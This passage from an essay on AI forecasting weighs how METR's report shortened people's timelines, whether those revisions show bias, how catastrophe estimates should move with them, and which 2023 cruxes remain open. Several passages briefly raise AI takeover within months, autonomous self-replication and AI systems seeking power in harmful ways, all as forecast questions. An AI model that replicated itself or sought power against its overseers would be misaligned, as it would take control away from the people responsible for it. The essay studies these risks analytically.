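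However, these estimates are less certain than they appear. When METR changed its assumptions about how hard the tests were, its estimates of the speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times. If AI caused 80% of the increase in each case, AI alone would have raised the pace to between 1.08 and 2.5 times the old rate. METR concluded that growth in computing power couldn't explain the acceleration, but the public version of its report omits the detailed evidence. Lifland and colleagues' calculations gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028, depending on the method.

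These revisions don't fit the idea that a bias fixed the group's dates in advance. The group may have accepted METR's report more readily because it supported the scenario that had made them well known. But the same motive should have made them reluctant to push their dates back, which they did in 2025. Kokotajlo wrote that he felt fear, sadness and anger at the new forecast. This is slight evidence against wishful thinking, though people can dread an event and still enjoy having predicted it.

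### Other forecasters who revised

*'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reports that the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes several other people who reconsidered their timelines after METR's report, including the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030. Because they were responding to the same report, their revisions aren't independent evidence that superhuman AI is close. If METR made a mistake, they may all have moved their timelines too far.

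Some people made large revisions before the report. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who now works at METR, took back a forecast after less than two months. In January, the best model could complete software tasks that take a person about five hours, succeeding about half the time. Cotra predicted that this would rise to 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, METR had estimated about 12 hours for a newer model, which was nearly 1.3 of the roughly 2.3 doublings needed to get from five hours to 24. Cotra called the forecast much too conservative, but warned that the estimate for the new model was very uncertain, with a range from 5.3 to 66 hours.

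People also reconsidered when an expected advance failed to arrive. Ryan Greenblatt had found some arguments for very fast progress in 2025 reasonably compelling. If they were right, AI might have reached eight-hour tasks by that August. It hadn't, and in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt counted the lack of any very large jumps as evidence against the fastest scenarios.

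Greenblatt still thought progress had sped up, because task length had been doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with about 210 days historically. If a milestone is ten doublings away, AI will reach it in 3.7 years at the faster rate and 5.8 years at the slower one. A forecaster who moves a date by two years may therefore have changed their mind only about the recent trend, so a large revision doesn't show that they are easily excited.

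Some revisions are partly noise. One person who commented on the April update listed how their own dates compared with those in the update, then rechecked their numbers and corrected several without any new evidence, mostly towards slightly longer timelines. They admitted that their views weren't very stable "on reflection".

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, thinks many people should have shortened their timelines months before METR's report, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast their work was going. Someone who gives a 30% chance of superhuman AI by 2028, but is 80% sure that a coming report will raise this to 60%, should already give at least a 48% chance (80% of 60%). Mowshowitz also worries that others are now overreacting. He thinks the chance that AI able to take over AI research will arrive in 2027 is slightly less than 50%.

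Slow updating would explain why forecasts so often move in the same direction. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reports that the Metaculus community's date for general AI moved from 2049 in 2021 to 2037 in 2022 and 2033 in 2023. Two moves in the same direction are weak evidence of slow updating, since unbiased forecasters would make them about half the time. A longer run would be better evidence, and other forecasters kept underestimating AI after 2023. In March 2025, many readers accused Todd of believing the company heads' hype, but he later found that his numbers had been too low.

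Public revisions are a selected sample, though. Suppose that out of 1,000 forecasters, 100 shorten their timelines a lot, 50 lengthen them and 850 leave them alone. If 50 of the first group, 10 of the second and 17 of the third write about their timelines, readers will see 77 posts. About 65% of these will announce shorter timelines, although only 10% of the forecasters shortened theirs. The Forecasting Research Institute's monthly panel is a better guide because it surveys the same people whether or not they have changed their forecasts. In that panel, both experts and superforecasters came to expect AI to change society more.

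A person can also update correctly and remain biased. Suppose the evidence supports a 20% chance of AGI by some date. An unbiased forecaster estimates 20%, but another forecaster's enthusiasm leads them to estimate 50%. Both then see a result that is twice as likely if AGI will arrive by that date as if it won't. The unbiased forecaster should move from 20% to 33%, and the enthusiast from 50% to 67%. If they do, both have responded correctly to the result, but the enthusiast's estimate is still too high.

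### Did estimates of catastrophe move too?

Some people who shortened their timelines now describe the danger as more urgent. Mowshowitz reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, thinks AI could take over within six to 12 months and wants developers to pause. Lifland and colleagues also call for a pause, because they think companies are not on track to align an AI that can replace their researchers. But their headline forecasts are about when such AI will arrive, and someone can expect a danger sooner without thinking it more likely overall.

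For many forecasters, a shorter timeline should have only a small effect on the estimated chance of catastrophe by 2100. In the 2023 collaboration, both groups gave powerful AI about a 90% chance of existing by then. If a concerned participant put the chance of catastrophe at 20% and thought only powerful AI could cause one, becoming certain that it would exist by 2100 would raise their estimate to about 22%. The estimate would rise further only if they thought an earlier arrival left people less time to prepare.

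The medians from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel also imply a modest change in risk estimates. Experts gave AI a 2% chance of killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress was slow, and 10% if it was rapid. If those were the only two possibilities, an expert who held both views and raised the chance of rapid progress from 50% to 80% would raise their estimate of the overall risk from 6% to 8.4%.

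Superforecasters' median estimate of the risk of extinction stayed low even when the tournament's organisers told them to assume AGI by 2070. So they aren't necessarily being stubborn if their timelines have moved more than their extinction estimates.

The median sceptic in the 2023 study expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future only in 2450, and placed most of the risk of very bad outcomes after 2100. A sceptic who now expects this displacement by 2050 should move much of the risk into this century or give a new reason for leaving it where it was. If many sceptics did neither, that would be better evidence of motivated reasoning than a low forecast is. Researchers could test this by asking the same sceptics again when they expect the displacement and how much of the risk they place in this century.

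### What has happened to the cruxes from 2023?

OpenAI's solution to a Millennium Prize problem seems to answer one of the 2023 questions, which asked whether AI would solve one of a list of famous open problems in mathematics by 2030. The solution should have surprised the concerned group slightly more than the sceptics, since the concerned group had thought it less likely. But the median sceptic had expected a solution to make almost no difference to their estimate of the risk, so a sceptic who keeps a low estimate now is being consistent. Rosenberg and colleagues found that progress in many other AI abilities was also a weak crux.

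The best crux in the study is whether METR or a similar group will find, by the end of 2030, that AI can replicate autonomously. METR's November report doesn't settle this, because it measured how fast Anthropic's models were improving rather than whether they could copy themselves. Unless a group reports such a finding sooner, the question will stay open until the deadline.

Anyone who checks the cruxes early will therefore see mostly positive answers. Only a negative answer to the METR question would bring Blake and Yael closer together, so they could not converge on it before 2030.

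The two groups also said they would respond to different kinds of evidence. The sceptics' top cruxes mostly concerned lethal technologies and AI systems seeking power in harmful ways, while the concerned group's mostly concerned alignment. A breakthrough in alignment might therefore reassure the concerned group without changing the sceptics' estimates. Even a big change among sceptics could look small to an outsider. One sceptic wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". A move from 0.1% to 1% would be a tenfold increase but still leave a sceptic far below the concerned group's 20%.

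Researchers would need to question the same 22 people again to learn whether participants have changed their minds as they predicted. The concerned group's reaction to political attention in 2023 gives some reason to doubt those predictions.

### How people respond to arguments and new data

Newcomers to the subject may change their minds much more easily than forecasters who have argued about it for years. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares the audience's answers before and after the Harvard event, which included a talk and a two-sided conversation. The median estimate of existential risk from advanced AI, if it develops unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%, a large change for a single event. Afterwards, 96% of respondents agreed that the risk should be a global priority.

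People who already knew more about the subject changed their estimates less, with a correlation of −0.38 between familiarity and the size of the change. We would expect this if people were learning new arguments, because those who had heard them before had less to learn. It also fits the 2023 collaboration, where well-informed forecasters barely changed their forecasts. But people who knew the subject may have started with higher estimates, which would have left them less room to rise.

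People whose estimates rose more also tended to become more confident (a correlation of 0.29). The researchers take this as a sign that people had really updated their beliefs, but a persuasive speaker could produce the same result by making people both more worried and more certain. Researchers could separate these explanations by sending a random half of the audience to an equally good talk by a sceptic. If that half's estimates fell by as much as the others' rose, the audience would mostly be following whoever spoke. If both halves moved in the same direction, the arguments would be a more likely cause.

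Scholars who run adversarial collaborations can respond to new data as well as arguments. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports replies from 29 of the 87 participants contacted, representing 13 of 18 such projects. About 34% of those who replied reported that beliefs had changed. Some who gave more complicated answers said the work had shown when each side's theory held, a change of mind that a yes-or-no answer would miss.

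None of the 29 said that the results favoured their opponent's view more than their own, and five complained that their opponent hadn't changed enough. This could be motivated reasoning, as the researchers acknowledge. It could also be selection, because scholars whose theories did badly may have been less willing to reply, and everyone who replied came from a finished or nearly finished project. Or the results may really have been mixed. A neutral moderator of several projects had never seen anyone change their mind entirely, but thought the results hadn't warranted it, since they usually showed that both sides had been exaggerating.

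The researchers suggest that before a study begins, scholars write down their beliefs and how various results would affect those beliefs. This would make it harder to reinterpret a result that went against them. The 22 forecasters in the 2023 collaboration have already done this for the questions that end in 2030, so anyone who asks them again can compare their new estimates with the ones they said they would give.
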